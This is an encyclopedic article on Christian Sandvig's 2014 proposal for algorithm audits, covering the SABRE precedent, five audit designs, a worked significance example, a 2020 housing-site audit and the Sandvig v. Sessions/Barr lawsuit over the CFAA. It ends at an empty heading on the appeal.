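# Christian Sandvig and the founding methods of algorithm auditing

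## Why Sandvig and his co-authors proposed auditing algorithms

An algorithm audit is a systematic test of what an automated system does, designed to find discrimination or other harmful behaviour. Researchers have run such tests on search engines, online shops, advertising networks and job sites, often without the owner's help. The method takes its name and much of its logic from the audit study, a field experiment that social scientists have used since the 1970s to measure discrimination by landlords and employers. In 2014, Christian Sandvig, a communication scholar at the University of Michigan, and three colleagues from the University of Illinois proposed applying audit studies to online platforms.

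Sandvig earned his doctorate in communication at Stanford. Sandvig (2024), in *Short Curriculum Vita*, lists a fellowship in information policy at Oxford, ten years of teaching at Illinois and, from 2012, a post at Michigan, where he directs the Center for Ethics, Society, and Computing. On his web page, he says he studies the consequences of AI systems that curate and organize culture and information. His co-authors were Kevin Hamilton, an artist and historian of digital media; Karrie Karahalios, a computer scientist who studies how people read social cues online; and Cedric Langbort, a game theorist who was teaching aerospace engineering. They presented their paper in Seattle on May 22, 2014, at a meeting on data and discrimination that preceded the annual conference of the International Communication Association.

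### SABRE and "Crandall's complaint"

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) begins with SABRE, an airline reservation system that American Airlines and IBM started work on in 1951 and launched in 1960. Until then, clerks had marked seats on charts with push-pins, and a booking could take three hours. SABRE cut that to a few minutes, and by the mid-1970s travel agents across the United States were booking through its terminals.

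The terminals also sold other airlines' flights, which made them more useful to agents and gave American control over how its competitors appeared on the screen. Employees noticed that agents tended to choose the first flight on the list even when it was not the best match for the request. A group inside the company, which called its work "screen science", looked for ranking criteria that favored American's own network, such as particular connecting points or nonstop service. Eventually the bias became obvious to everyone, because the first result was often an American flight that took much longer and cost much more than the alternatives. Other airlines did this too. GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that before federal rules were introduced in 1984, the airline-owned systems listed their owners' flights first.

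Travel agents and competitors noticed that the system favoured American's flights, and the Department of Justice and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated the airline business, opened antitrust investigations. Robert Crandall, American's president, did not deny the bias. He testified that the preferential display of American's flights, and the market share it brought, was "the competitive raison d'etre" for having built the system. Sandvig and his colleagues say he testified before Congress, while HASTAC's *Auditing AI* (2026), a review of a later book that retells the case, places the testimony at a Civil Aeronautics Board hearing in 1983. Both accounts quote the same words. In 2014, Sandvig and his colleagues gave the name "Crandall's complaint" to the attitude behind them, which questions why anyone would pay to build and run an expensive algorithm without being free to bias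 it in their own favour.

The Board responded with rules in 1984. The later text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Display of information* (2012), barred systems from ordering flights by any factor relating to the airline's identity. It also required them to give "any person upon request" the current ranking criteria, the weight of each one, and the specifications that programmers had used to construct the algorithm.

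These rules had lapsed a decade before the 2014 paper appeared. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) ended most of them in January 2004 and the display rules six months later. By then the US airlines had sold their stakes in the reservation systems and were selling more and more tickets through their own websites. The department kept the display rules longer because it expected that systems might otherwise bias their screens at once. Today the Code of Federal Regulations' *Minimum disclosure requirements for biased displays* requires a system that favours certain airlines to post a notice at the top of the results saying that the order is not neutral, which discloses much less than the programmers' specifications would.

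### Harm that satisfied users do not see

Sandvig and his colleagues argue that an algorithm can satisfy its users while also serving another purpose, so a search engine could cause harm without losing users. They cite a test published in 2010 by the economist Benjamin Edelman, who found that Google always listed its own service, Google Health, first for health-related searches, although the company had said publicly that it would never hard-code such a preference. Someone looking up a symptom might be just as content with Google Health as with the Mayo Clinic. The harm fell on Google's competitors, and users would have had great difficulty noticing it.

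A second example involves no lawbreaking or bad intent. In 2012, a group of women who posted videos on YouTube found that they could earn more from advertising by marking their videos as "responses" to popular clips about current events and using pictures of their own cleavage as the preview image. Sandvig and his co-authors reasoned that if YouTube's recommender picked up on this pattern everywhere, it would steer people from political news to breasts, and could produce misogyny and depress political participation. This is the weaker of the two examples, because they concede in footnotes that nobody had studied the consequences and that many viewers objected to the videos.

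Both cases led them to conclude that researchers needed to run many controlled tests and compare the results statistically. One bad search result can have many causes, and because platforms personalize what they display, one person's experience reveals little about anyone else's. Social science already had a procedure for running such tests, which could show whether minority tenants are less likely to find housing through a matching site, or whether an online shop charges more in some neighbourhoods.

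### How an audit study works

In 2014, Sandvig and his co-authors described a common audit design, which they took from the sociologist Devah Pager. Researchers write two résumés that show equal education and experience, and put a name on each that signals race, such as "Emily" on one and "Lakisha" on the other. They choose at random, often by coin toss, which version each real employer receives, and then count the replies. Suppose 12 of every 100 employers answer Emily and 8 of every 100 answer Lakisha. Because the names were assigned at random, the two groups of employers should otherwise be alike, and with enough employers a gap of four percentage points is evidence that the name, and the race it signals, made the difference. Researchers deliberately keep the arithmetic this simple because lawyers use the results as evidence in discrimination suits, and a judge has to be able to follow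 them.

Tests of this kind are called correspondence tests because the first ones were sent by post. Researchers now also use e-mail. In a 2012 study, professors were less likely to answer an appointment request from a student they didn't know if the student's name suggested a woman or a member of a racial minority. The alternative is the in-person audit, in which hired "testers" apply for a job, ask for a mortgage or try to buy a car. It can detect discrimination that happens only face to face. But its results are harder to interpret, because two testers always differ in more than one respect, and testers who expect unfair treatment may subtly provoke it.

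In an audit study, the researcher sends an application that would not otherwise have existed and observes what happens to it. A financial auditor, by contrast, examines existing records and asks, as Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* puts it, whether the numbers add up and match reality. Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing.

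### The ethical bargain

Audit studies break rules that most other research on people must follow. The researchers lie to their subjects and do not ask for consent, and many published studies do not mention telling the subjects afterwards. They waste the time of honest employers as well as dishonest ones. They also try to show that some of their subjects are behaving immorally or even criminally, although academic studies report how common discrimination is and do not name offenders.

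Sandvig and colleagues argue that scholars accept audits done without consent because of the Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles that underlies US research ethics. Under those principles, researchers weigh a study's risks against its benefits, and they can forgo ordinary safeguards such as consent when the knowledge is important enough. Evidence of racial discrimination in housing or hiring meets that standard, and each landlord or employer loses only a few minutes.

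Sandvig and his co-authors also describe a study that did not meet this standard. In 2001 a Columbia University business school professor who wanted to study customer service wrote to New York restaurants, falsely claiming that their food had poisoned him. Some owners grew suspicious and complained. The dean called the project "an egregious error in judgment", and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued the professor and the university for libel and emotional distress. The professor never finished the study, and it may not have involved random assignment at all, so it is a parallel case rather than an example of a failed audit. It did not meet the standard because studying customer service is a weak reason to deceive anyone, and a letter accusing a restaurant of making a customer ill does more damage than an extra résumé sent to an employer.

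### What changes when the target is an algorithm

Sandvig and his co-authors proposed that researchers use a design analogous to the audit study to investigate discrimination by Internet platforms' algorithms. They wanted audits to cover other socially harmful behaviour as well, and they admitted that some of their designs stretched the meaning of "audit".

A housing audit samples many landlords to estimate how common discrimination is, and no single landlord affects the result much. Online markets are far more concentrated. Google's share of searches was as high as 98% in some countries, so Sandvig and his co-authors considered it "silly or disingenuous" to present a study of search engines as anything other than a study of Google. An audit of a search engine therefore samples searches or users on one system, and its finding applies to one named company.

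Auditing an algorithm also requires more tests. Sandvig and his co-authors did not expect a handful of research assistants to produce enough data to detect discrimination by an algorithm, particularly when nobody knows in advance which kind to look for. Every platform has its own accounts, forms and technical interfaces, so researchers would probably have to build software for each one.

Sandvig and his colleagues expected audits to meet "organized and powerful corporate opposition", especially from guilty companies. A landlord in a 1970s study did not know about the test and had no reason to fear the published average, but a large company named in a study's title has every reason to resist and lawyers to help it do so. The researchers compared the work to investigative reporting or a prosecution.

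Algorithm audits also inherit a limit from earlier audit studies. A résumé test measures employers' first replies, but not what happens in interviews or who saw the job advertisement. In its summary of a later critique, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that a hiring manager can ignore the candidates a fair program suggests, and a judge can disregard a program's advice on bail. An audit of the programs' outputs would miss both.

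### "Regulation toward auditability"

The rule for SABRE had forbidden a kind of misbehaviour and required the owner to publish its method. For modern platforms, Sandvig and colleagues instead recommended "regulation toward auditability", meaning that the law should ensure that outsiders can test a system. They doubted that publishing code would be enough, since few people can predict what a large program will do with personal data just by reading its code.

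Sandvig and his co-authors argued that society in the 1970s tolerated researchers who lied freely and took up innocent people's time to test for discrimination, because the results were worth it. Forty years later, running the same test by computer would hardly burden a large platform, which would probably not notice it. Yet the test could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US federal law against unauthorized access to computers, and some scholarly associations told their members never to break a website's terms of service. The move from face-to-face discrimination to algorithms therefore had "the net effect of protecting the wicked".

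Sandvig and his co-authors first asked for an exception in the CFAA for audits in the public interest. They also wanted scholarly associations to treat terms of service as the Belmont Report treats consent, as something to weigh against the value of the research, which would mean that an ethical researcher should sometimes disobey a platform's stated wishes. Their third request was for "a kind of algorithm observatory", an institution through which government, researchers, advocates or concerned users would routinely audit platforms. They noted that competitors had often exposed a company's misconduct in the past, as with the antitrust complaints about SABRE. But a tenant whom a matching site quietly passes over usually can't afford to bring such a complaint, as a rival airline can, and may never know there is anything to complain about, which is a good argument for a public body.

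The observatory was still a rough proposal, with no budget or legal form. Sandvig and his co-authors also acknowledged a harder problem, which was that algorithms had no equivalent of the accounting standards that financial auditors use to check a company's books. Even if an audit established exactly how a platform ranks its results, people might still disagree about whether the ranking is acceptable.

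### The name and the practice

Sandvig's group claims to have named the method. His lab's *Projects* web page describes "algorithm auditing" as "a phrase coined by our lab". The author note to the 2026 book *Auditing AI*, reproduced in Allstora's *Auditing AI* (2026), credits members of the book's writing collective with coining "algorithm audit" in 2014; Berkman Klein Center's *Auditing AI* (2026) lists Sandvig and Karahalios among the collective's eleven members. Both statements come from the people who would receive the credit, and neither offers evidence that nobody used the words earlier. The 2014 text fits the claim, since it proposed the phrase and defended the use of "audit", which would have been odd if the term had been in common use. The wording still varied that summer, when Social Science Space's *A Social Science Audit for Facebook's News Feed* (2014) reported on a discussion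 with Sandvig at Harvard about "social science audits of algorithms".

Researchers were auditing algorithms before Sandvig and his colleagues proposed it. The earliest study listed in *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a literature review of algorithm audits, dates from 2012. In it, Jakub Mikians and colleagues used fictitious users to look for price discrimination online, and they followed it in 2013 with a study of real volunteers. The same year, Latanya Sweeney searched for people's names on the web and found that advertisements suggesting an arrest record appeared more often beside names given mostly to Black children. Her study was very nearly the Emily and Lakisha test, with an advertising system in place of the employer. Sandvig and his colleagues cited some earlier work, including Edelman's test and a 2012 *Wall Street Journal* investigation into websites that varied their prices,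 but they did not cite Mikians or Sweeney.

*Problematic Machine Behavior* reasonably describes the 2014 paper as a review of methods, since other researchers had already tried at least three of its five designs: automated collection of web pages, fictitious users and recruited volunteers. Sandvig and his co-authors organized these techniques into one scheme and linked them to the housing tests of the 1970s, which gave researchers a precedent to cite when a company or an ethics board objected.

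## The five audit designs and what each can show

Sandvig and colleagues described five ways to audit a platform, each with a small diagram showing the researcher's position relative to the platform and its users. In a code audit, the researcher reads the platform's code. In a noninvasive user audit, she questions ordinary users. In a scraping audit, she uses a script to send requests directly to the platform. In a sock puppet audit, she uses programs that pose as users. In a crowdsourced or collaborative audit, she relies on real people who follow her instructions.

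The position determines what the researcher can control. To show that a user's race changed a result, she has to vary race and hold everything else constant, which most of the designs do not let her do.

### Code audit

In a code audit, the researcher obtains the algorithm and studies it, as anyone could have done with SABRE under the 1984 rules. She puts nothing into the live platform, and its owner may not know what she is looking for.

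Sandvig and his co-authors nevertheless thought this design unlikely to work. Companies treat their algorithms as trade secrets and would rarely disclose them unless legally required. Disclosure would also help spammers, who constantly try to game rankings. Reddit, a discussion site that ranks posts by users' votes, published its code except for a part known as "vote fuzzing", which it kept secret so that spam programs could not exploit it. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale had proposed that trusted experts hold algorithms in escrow and examine them on the public's behalf. This would keep the algorithms from spammers, and the co-authors called it "a noble proposal".

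It would not deal with their main objection, that code seldom reveals discrimination without the data it runs on. Suppose a rental site moves applicants up its list for every year they have spent at their present address. The code does not mention race. Whether it pushes Black applicants down the list depends on whether they have moved more often than white applicants, and we can learn that only from the data. When a formula combines many such variables, even an expert can hardly predict its results without entering actual values.

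Expert programmers disagreed publicly about what Reddit's published ranking code did, and people who investigated fed data into the code and examined the output. The dispute was about how the ranking worked, not discrimination, so it supports only the general point that reading a program may not settle what it does. It also suggests that a code audit is much more useful when the researcher can run the code on realistic data.

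### Noninvasive user audit

A noninvasive user audit collects information about people's normal use of a platform. Users might answer a survey, or agree to share all their search queries and the results. Because the researcher never interacts with the platform, she is unlikely to break its terms of service.

The researcher also controls none of the conditions, so causes are hard to establish. If poorer users receive worse search results, the search engine may be treating them differently, or they may be typing different queries or using older phones. A survey can't detect discrimination against a group it has barely reached, so an audit of racial and economic injustice needs a racially and economically diverse sample, which is expensive to recruit.

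Self-reports also introduce errors, because people forget and adjust their answers towards what they think is respectable. Sandvig and colleagues cite error rates as high as 50% in survey research that compared what people said they did with what they had done. In a well-known example, many non-voters say they voted. Nobody yet knew which questions about online life would prompt similarly inaccurate answers, though the co-authors guessed that "How many friends do you have on Facebook?" might be one.

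With screenshots, saved pages or a browser plug-in, researchers would not have to rely on users' memories, and the co-authors thought this could make the design workable on a large scale. But these tools also make the study more intrusive. Users may not want to share their medical searches or bank pages, and many are reluctant to discuss their race or income, so the design is weakest on some of the subjects that matter most in discrimination research.

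### Scraping audit

In a scraping audit, a script sends many requests to a platform and saves the replies. The 2014 paper's example comes from *The Atlantic*, where a journalist went through Netflix's web addresses one by one and found that the service sorted films into 76,897 "micro-genres", including "Critically-acclaimed Emotional Underdog Movies". A survey of viewers would not have produced that list. The diagram for this design puts the researcher and the users on opposite sides of the platform because the script does not behave like a user. It may use a technical interface that ordinary visitors never see, or send requests far faster than a person could.

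Sandvig and colleagues say that scraping involves no random assignment or manipulation and so, like a survey, has trouble establishing causes. This is true of their Netflix example, which is an inventory, but it is too strict as a general rule because a researcher can vary the queries even when she cannot vary who seems to be asking. In her 2013 study of advertisements, Latanya Sweeney varied the names she searched for, which was effectively a manipulation. Scraping can therefore show how a platform treats different requests for public information, but it shows little about how the platform treats different people.

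Scraping also carried legal risk. Terms of service often forbid automated downloading, even of public pages, and a lawyer had advised one of the four co-authors that scraping was almost certainly illegal under the CFAA.

### Sock puppet audit

A sock puppet audit closely resembles the traditional audit study but uses programs instead of hired testers. The researcher creates false accounts or artificial web traffic, gives each puppet a trait, makes all of them perform the same actions and records what the platform returns. As in a résumé test, a large enough gap between the groups is evidence that the trait caused it. Puppets can enter parts of a service that are closed to the public. They can also represent people with HIV, gay people or people in poverty, so no one has to reveal such things to a researcher.

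The method puts false data into the platform, which can affect other people. If a recommender learns from clicks, a puppet's clicks may change what real users see. Sandvig and his co-authors asked how much false data an audit would need to detect misbehaviour, and whether that amount would disturb the algorithm. They left the question open but expected large platforms to absorb the data without trouble. *Problematic Machine Behavior* later used the term "carrier puppet" for a puppet whose effects may reach real users.

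The co-authors worried more about the law. They understood the CFAA to let a website's operator define authorized access, and operators' terms prohibited automated use. An operator was unlikely to permit a study designed to catch it misbehaving. Sock puppets were riskier than scraping in one respect, because the operator could claim that the false data had harmed its service. The co-authors concluded that the design was unlikely to be workable in very many important situations. They allowed one exception, for a company that agreed to an independent audit to win public trust.

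Other researchers were already using this design despite the legal risk, and they were getting the kind of result that Sandvig's group wanted. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) used simulated men and women to visit the *Times of India* website and recorded the ads that Google served there. An ad headed "$200k+ Jobs - Execs Only" appeared 1,816 times to 402 of the simulated men and 311 times to 60 of the simulated women.

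### Crowdsourced or collaborative audit

The last design replaces the programs with people. Sandvig and colleagues considered it the most useful and promising of the five, partly for legal reasons. The CFAA's limits on unauthorized use were unlikely to apply to a real person using a platform that accepts new accounts from anyone, and terms of service that ban bots do not ban human visitors. They admitted it seemed absurd for the law to forbid a researcher from using a program to imitate a user but allow the researcher to pay a person to do the same work.

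To recruit enough testers, the co-authors turned to Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where thousands of people do small online tasks for pay. A researcher could hire people around the world to run the same searches and save the results. This varies the testers' location without deceiving anyone, and a few ordinary searches hardly count as false data.

In what the co-authors called a collaborative audit, the researcher could save money by recruiting volunteers who care about the problem. They saw a rough forerunner in BiddingForTravel, a website where customers of the travel company Priceline reported their hotel bids and whether they had succeeded. By comparing these reports, members came to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline displayed as advice was false. The co-authors hoped that similar groups might form among patients or credit card holders, and that researchers would make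 their work more systematic.

Human testers have a legal advantage, but they provide somewhat weaker evidence. Researchers cannot assign race, income or search history to testers who act as themselves. Testers who pretend to be someone else can take on assigned traits, but they then give the platform false information, as sock puppets do. The co-authors acknowledged that this ethical problem remained. They did not discuss whether testers with made-up identities would also break terms that forbid false accounts, and this omission weakens their claim that human testers avoid most of the legal trouble.

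For *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) recruited 300 people through Mechanical Turk, 200 to search on Google and 100 on Bing. On average, 11.7% of Google's results and 15.8% of Bing's differed because of personalization. These searches showed how much personalization real people encountered but not what caused it, so the researchers also created accounts that differed in one feature at a time, such as browser or search history. Only being logged in and the location of the user's IP address had a measurable effect.

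Later researchers have often wanted that second kind of control. *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (2024), a study of abortion videos on YouTube, considered the five designs and chose one close to sock puppets for their flexibility. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) argues that audits with real users are hard to scale and cannot show what the platform would have done for the same person with a different profile.

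The table compares the designs as they stood in 2014. The ratings of cost are rough, because they depend heavily on the platform.

| Design | Control over inputs | Causal strength | Main cost | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | None from reading; high if the researcher can run the code | Weak without data | Expert time | Low if the owner discloses the code |
| Noninvasive user audit | None | Weak | A diverse sample | Low |
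| Scraping audit | Queries only | Weak to moderate | Software | High |
| Sock puppet audit | Queries and user traits | Strong with random assignment | Software and accounts | High |
| Crowdsourced or collaborative audit | Queries; traits only if testers pretend | Moderate to strong | Pay or recruitment | Low if testers act as themselves |

### Telling discrimination from noise

Even with full control over the sock puppets, a researcher has to decide whether the gap she finds is larger than chance would produce. In a hypothetical audit, she sends 100 puppets with a white profile and 100 with a Black profile to the same rental site. The site shows a particular listing to 40 of the white profiles and 25 of the Black profiles, a gap of 15 percentage points.

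If race made no difference, both groups would have the same underlying chance of receiving the listing. The best estimate of that chance comes from pooling the groups, which gives 65 out of 200, or 32.5%. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is then

√(0.325 × 0.675 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.066,

or 6.6 percentage points. Dividing 15 by 6.6 gives a z-score of about 2.3. If race made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about twice in 100 audits (p ≈ 0.02), which is below the 5% threshold that researchers commonly use. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 28 points, so the audit gives fair evidence that a gap exists and only a vague idea of its size.

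This calculation is valid only if the 200 puppets are independent of one another, and they may not be. Several puppets may share an internet address or visit at the same moment, and anything unusual the site does to one would then affect the others too. Suppose this doubles the variance. The standard error rises to about 9.4 points, z falls to about 1.6 and p rises to about 0.11, so the same 15-point gap no longer passes the threshold. In effect, the researcher has 50 independent puppets in each group instead of 100. If ten puppets from the same group share each address, a correlation of only about 0.11 between their results is enough to double the variance.

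The researcher can avoid much of the problem by running equal numbers of puppets from both groups at each address at the same time, so that any quirk of the address affects both groups alike. She should also count puppets instead of appearances, because repeated displays to one puppet are not separate tests. The executive job ad in the Google experiment appeared 1,816 times to simulated men, but those appearances were spread over 402 puppets. Finally, she should decide in advance which trait to examine. If she tests 20 traits that have no effect, she can expect about one to pass the 5% threshold by chance.

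Even a carefully planned audit can contain noise, because a platform can give different answers to identical requests. Hannák and colleagues explain that a search company updates its index of pages, keeps slightly different copies of that index in its data centres, and tests altered results on some visitors. An earlier search can also affect the next one. When the researchers searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, the results included the chain's stores in Hawaii.

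A researcher therefore needs to compare identical puppets with each other. *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* (2021), a study of Amazon, gave every control account a twin that performed the same tasks. Any difference between the twins was noise, and the researchers attributed a difference between treatment and control accounts to personalization only if it was larger than this noise.

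In the invented example, the researcher could run many pairs of groups, each with 100 identical puppets, and count how often the two groups in a pair differ by 15 points or more. The simple formula predicts a difference that large in about one pair in 40. If it occurs in about one in nine, the puppets are not independent, and the more cautious p-value of 0.11 is the right one. She doesn't need to know whether the cause is a shared address, an update to the index or something else inside the company.

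### The 2020 audit of online housing

Six years after the proposal, Sandvig and Karahalios helped apply it to housing, where audit studies began. They used sock puppets, the design they had expected to be unworkable in many important cases. In *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020) begin by noting that researchers had rigorous methods for testing landlords and estate agents under the US Fair Housing Act, but nothing similar for housing websites.

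A program has no race or gender, and a housing website's operators don't see its visitors, so the researchers had to train each profile by building an online identity that websites could associate with a demographic group. They also set out requirements for verifying profiles. Verification matters because if the training leaves no signal that a website can detect, the audit will find no discrimination even on a site that discriminates heavily. The method also let them build profiles that combined traits, such as profiles of Black women.

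The team ran two audits with these profiles. In one, which Asplund (2019) first described in a master's thesis, the puppets visited several websites, and the researchers tested whether the number of housing advertisements depended on a profile's perceived race or gender. In the other, the puppets visited major housing and real estate sites, and the researchers compared the order in which each site recommended properties. Order matters because people favour what comes first, as American Airlines had learned from travel agents.

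Data collection ran from December 7, 2018 to March 19, 2019. The dataset that Karahalios (2020) published with the paper includes each advertisement's image, when and on which page it appeared, and the profile's training. After software removed duplicates, the researchers sorted the images by interest and targeting. For each visit to a housing site, the dataset gives the location searched and the location, price and number of rooms of the top listings. Other researchers can therefore check the comparisons, although nobody can repeat the visits under the same conditions.

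Asplund and colleagues found differences by race in the number and type of housing advertisements, and gender bias in the property recommendations. Depending on what the advertisements offer, a difference in type can be more serious than a difference in number, because a person who sees mostly bad offers may accept one, while a person who sees fewer ads can still search for a home.

The researchers looked for indirect discrimination, which they defined as a correlation between the content a person receives and a protected trait such as race, even if the system has no data on that trait and does not explicitly use it. This definition suits an outside audit because the researchers could not see which variables the systems used. It also fits the argument against code audits, because a system can discriminate in this sense even if its code never mentions race.

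However, the definition does not specify the cause. Advertisers may have chosen to target certain groups, or the advertising network may have predicted that some profiles were more likely to click, and a regulator would need to know which happened before deciding whom to hold responsible. The profiles are also imperfect substitutes for people. A browsing record that suggests a user's race may also suggest income or age, just as a name on a résumé can signal class along with race. The audits measured what websites displayed, so they cannot show whether anyone lost a home or paid more for one.

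The findings describe the platforms as they were in the winter of 2018–19, and such results can go out of date quickly. When *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* repeated its May experiment in July 2014, the two high-salary job ads appeared 48 times, down from 2,170, and all 48 went to simulated men.

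## The lawsuit over whether audit research is a crime

Sandvig and Karahalios planned to test housing websites for discrimination, but many of the sites prohibited bots in their terms of service. Ordinarily, a site might respond to a breach of its terms by closing the user's account or suing for breach of contract. The US Department of Justice, however, interpreted the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) broadly enough to make some breaches a crime. In June 2016, the two researchers and three other plaintiffs sued the Attorney General, arguing that the law violated their constitutional rights.

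### How breaking a website's terms could be a crime

The plaintiffs challenged section 1030(a)(2)(C) of the CFAA, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called the Access Provision in *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018). It punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or who "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information from a protected computer. The court explained that almost every computer on the internet counts as protected, including web servers. A first offence carries a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and a later offence up to ten years. The maximum for a first offence rises to five years if the offender acted for financial gain or to further another crime or a civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than $5,000.

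The provision depends on the word "authorization" and does not mention terms of service. But if a website's terms allow only real people using their own names, a prosecutor can argue that a researcher with a false account has no authorization and commits a crime when she records what the site displays. Prosecutors had already made a similar argument in *United States v. Drew*, against a woman who set up a false Myspace account to bully her daughter's teenage classmate. The jury acquitted her of a felony, and the judge threw out her misdemeanour conviction, ruling that the law would be unconstitutionally vague if it covered breaches of terms of service.

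### The plaintiffs and their two studies

In an interview for the University of Michigan's *What court decision on research to expose online discrimination means*, Sandvig traced the lawsuit to the 2014 paper, which had called for reform of the CFAA. He sued as a private citizen, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represented the plaintiffs without charge. His co-plaintiffs were Karahalios; Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, computer scientists at Northeastern University; and First Look Media Works, the publisher of the news site *The Intercept*.

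Sandvig and Karahalios planned a study much like the housing audit they later published, using bots as sock puppets and scraping the results. Mislove and Wilson wanted to test whether hiring websites rank candidates differently by race or gender. They would first collect the profiles of randomly chosen job seekers as a baseline, then pose as employers and record how each site ranked candidates. They would also invent job seekers with different demographic traits and have them apply for invented jobs. To keep real people from applying, they would label each job as fake in its title, and they would delete everything afterwards.

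The defendant was the Attorney General in his official capacity, so each new Attorney General automatically became the defendant. The same lawsuit is therefore called *Sandvig v. Sessions* in 2018, under Jeff Sessions, and *Sandvig v. Barr* in 2020, under William Barr.

### The 2018 ruling

The government asked Judge John Bates to dismiss the case. Nobody had threatened to prosecute the researchers, so they had to show standing, a large enough stake in the dispute for a court to hear it. They had to show that they planned to do something that the Constitution arguably protects and the law forbids, and that they faced a credible threat of prosecution. The government pointed to its 2014 charging policy, under which prosecution "may not be warranted" if a defendant had only broken a website's terms. The head of its computer crime section also swore that he did not expect such a prosecution.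 Bates ruled that neither statement was a promise not to prosecute, and that the researchers had standing.

The government also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech restrains the state, not private owners. The Supreme Court had let shopping centres turn away people handing out leaflets, and on this view a website could turn away researchers. Bates replied that "the Internet is different", relying on *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court had applied the First Amendment to a state law that kept former sex offenders off social media.

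Bates compared a website to a food truck on the National Mall in Washington, which is private property in a public place. The police can arrest a customer for breaking into the truck at night to copy the recipes, but not for telling the queue that the food is bad. Similarly, Bates wrote, the First Amendment does not protect someone who breaks into an e-mail account. But a site that lets anyone create an account remains part of the public forum, even if its owner attaches conditions to the accounts.

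Appeals courts had disagreed about whether people "exceed authorized access" under the Access Provision when they misuse information they are allowed to see. Bates adopted the narrower interpretation, under which the crime depends on what information a person obtains, not on why or how she obtains it.

This settled most of the questions about audit methods. Scraping a public page was "merely a particular use of information that plaintiffs are entitled to see". A bot gathered information its owner could have collected by hand, so using one was not a crime even if a site's rules banned it. But Bates concluded that creating false accounts would violate the Access Provision, because they opened parts of a hiring site that were closed to unregistered visitors.

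Sandvig's own claim ended there because the judge had found his plan legal. The housing study needed only pages that any visitor could see, so Sandvig and Karahalios would not be committing a crime by running it and no longer had grounds for a challenge.

Bates also dismissed four of the plaintiffs' constitutional claims. Three were that the provision covered too much protected speech, was too vague, and let private companies write criminal law. These claims depended on the idea that any breach of a website's terms could be a crime, but under Bates's reading it could not. The fourth was that terms forbidding criticism of a website would prevent people from taking complaints to Congress or the courts. Bates answered that such terms restrict the use of information, not access to it, and that the free speech claim already covered the point.

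The only claim that survived was Wilson and Mislove's argument that punishing them for their false accounts would violate their freedom of speech. The government had a significant interest in preventing digital theft and trespass, but it had not yet offered evidence that prosecuting people for harmless false statements would serve that interest.

### The government's defence

A year later, in its *Defendant's Memorandum in Support of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2019), the Department of Justice cited companies' statements about the damage that fake accounts do. Monster, a job site, charged employers for viewing résumés and said it could not knowingly bill them for fictitious ones. Glassdoor, where employees review their employers, asked users to contribute a review or something else of value to keep reading after a trial period. A fake user's contribution could distort the site's salary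 averages. Mislove himself agreed under questioning that fake users and job postings could harm an employment site.

The department also argued that nobody can tell in advance whether a fake account belongs to a civil rights researcher or a fraudster. It said that if a court made an exception for civil rights research but not for, say, political campaigning, the court would be favouring one kind of speech over another.

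These are good reasons to let a website delete fake accounts, but weaker reasons to prosecute the people who made them, because prosecutors can find out what an account was for before they bring charges. Mislove and Wilson also planned to label every invented job and job seeker as not real. This would spare employers some of the harm Monster described, but it would not keep false data out of Glassdoor's averages.

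The evidence that researchers feared prosecution was mixed. Sandvig said in 2020 that the government's arguments had "terrified" researchers and journalists. Yet Wilson and Mislove testified that they did not fear being prosecuted, and they had done similar research before. Mislove also testified that the possibility of exposing his students to prosecution weighed heavily on him. The government also argued that the two men had no concrete plans. Wilson explained that he had meant they had no software, timetable or students assigned to the project, although he already had funding and an ethics board's approval.

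### The 2020 ruling

In the District Court's second opinion, issued on March 27, 2020, after *Sandvig v. Sessions* had become *Sandvig v. Barr*, Bates again found that the researchers had standing, because the test was whether a credible threat existed, not whether they felt afraid. But he changed his mind about false accounts, ruling that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the CFAA.

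He divided the internet into public areas, which anyone may enter, and private areas, which require permission. A person accesses a private area "without authorization" only by bypassing an authentication gate, such as a password check, that admits only people who show they have access rights. Terms of service are not such a gate. A researcher who registers an invented job seeker and logs in with that account's own password does not bypass the gate, but someone who logs in with another person's password does. Mislove and Wilson also intended to pay wherever a site charged for access.

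Bates gave several reasons for this interpretation:

- **Notice.** People must be able to know what is criminal, but terms of service are long, dense and subject to change, and some sites merely link to them at the bottom of a page.
- **Private lawmaking.** If breaking terms were a crime, the owner of each website could write its own criminal law. Bates had rejected this argument as a separate constitutional claim in 2018, but now counted it in favour of a narrow reading.
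- **Lenity.** When a criminal statute remains ambiguous after a court has tried the usual methods of interpretation, the court must choose the narrower meaning.
- **Constitutional avoidance.** A court should prefer a plausible reading that does not raise serious constitutional problems, and the broad reading might have violated the First Amendment.

Bates applied the same reasoning to the phrase "exceeds authorized access". Since the planned research was not a crime, he dismissed the case as moot without deciding the First Amendment question. The researchers could therefore proceed under the existing statute, but they did not win a constitutional right to create false accounts. If Congress rewrote the CFAA to forbid such accounts, a court would have to decide the constitutional question.

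He also did not decide whether a researcher may use a real company's details to get into a private part of a site, as Wilson had once done on CareerBuilder, or whether a website can withdraw a visitor's authorization by sending a cease-and-desist letter.

### The appeal and *Van Buren*

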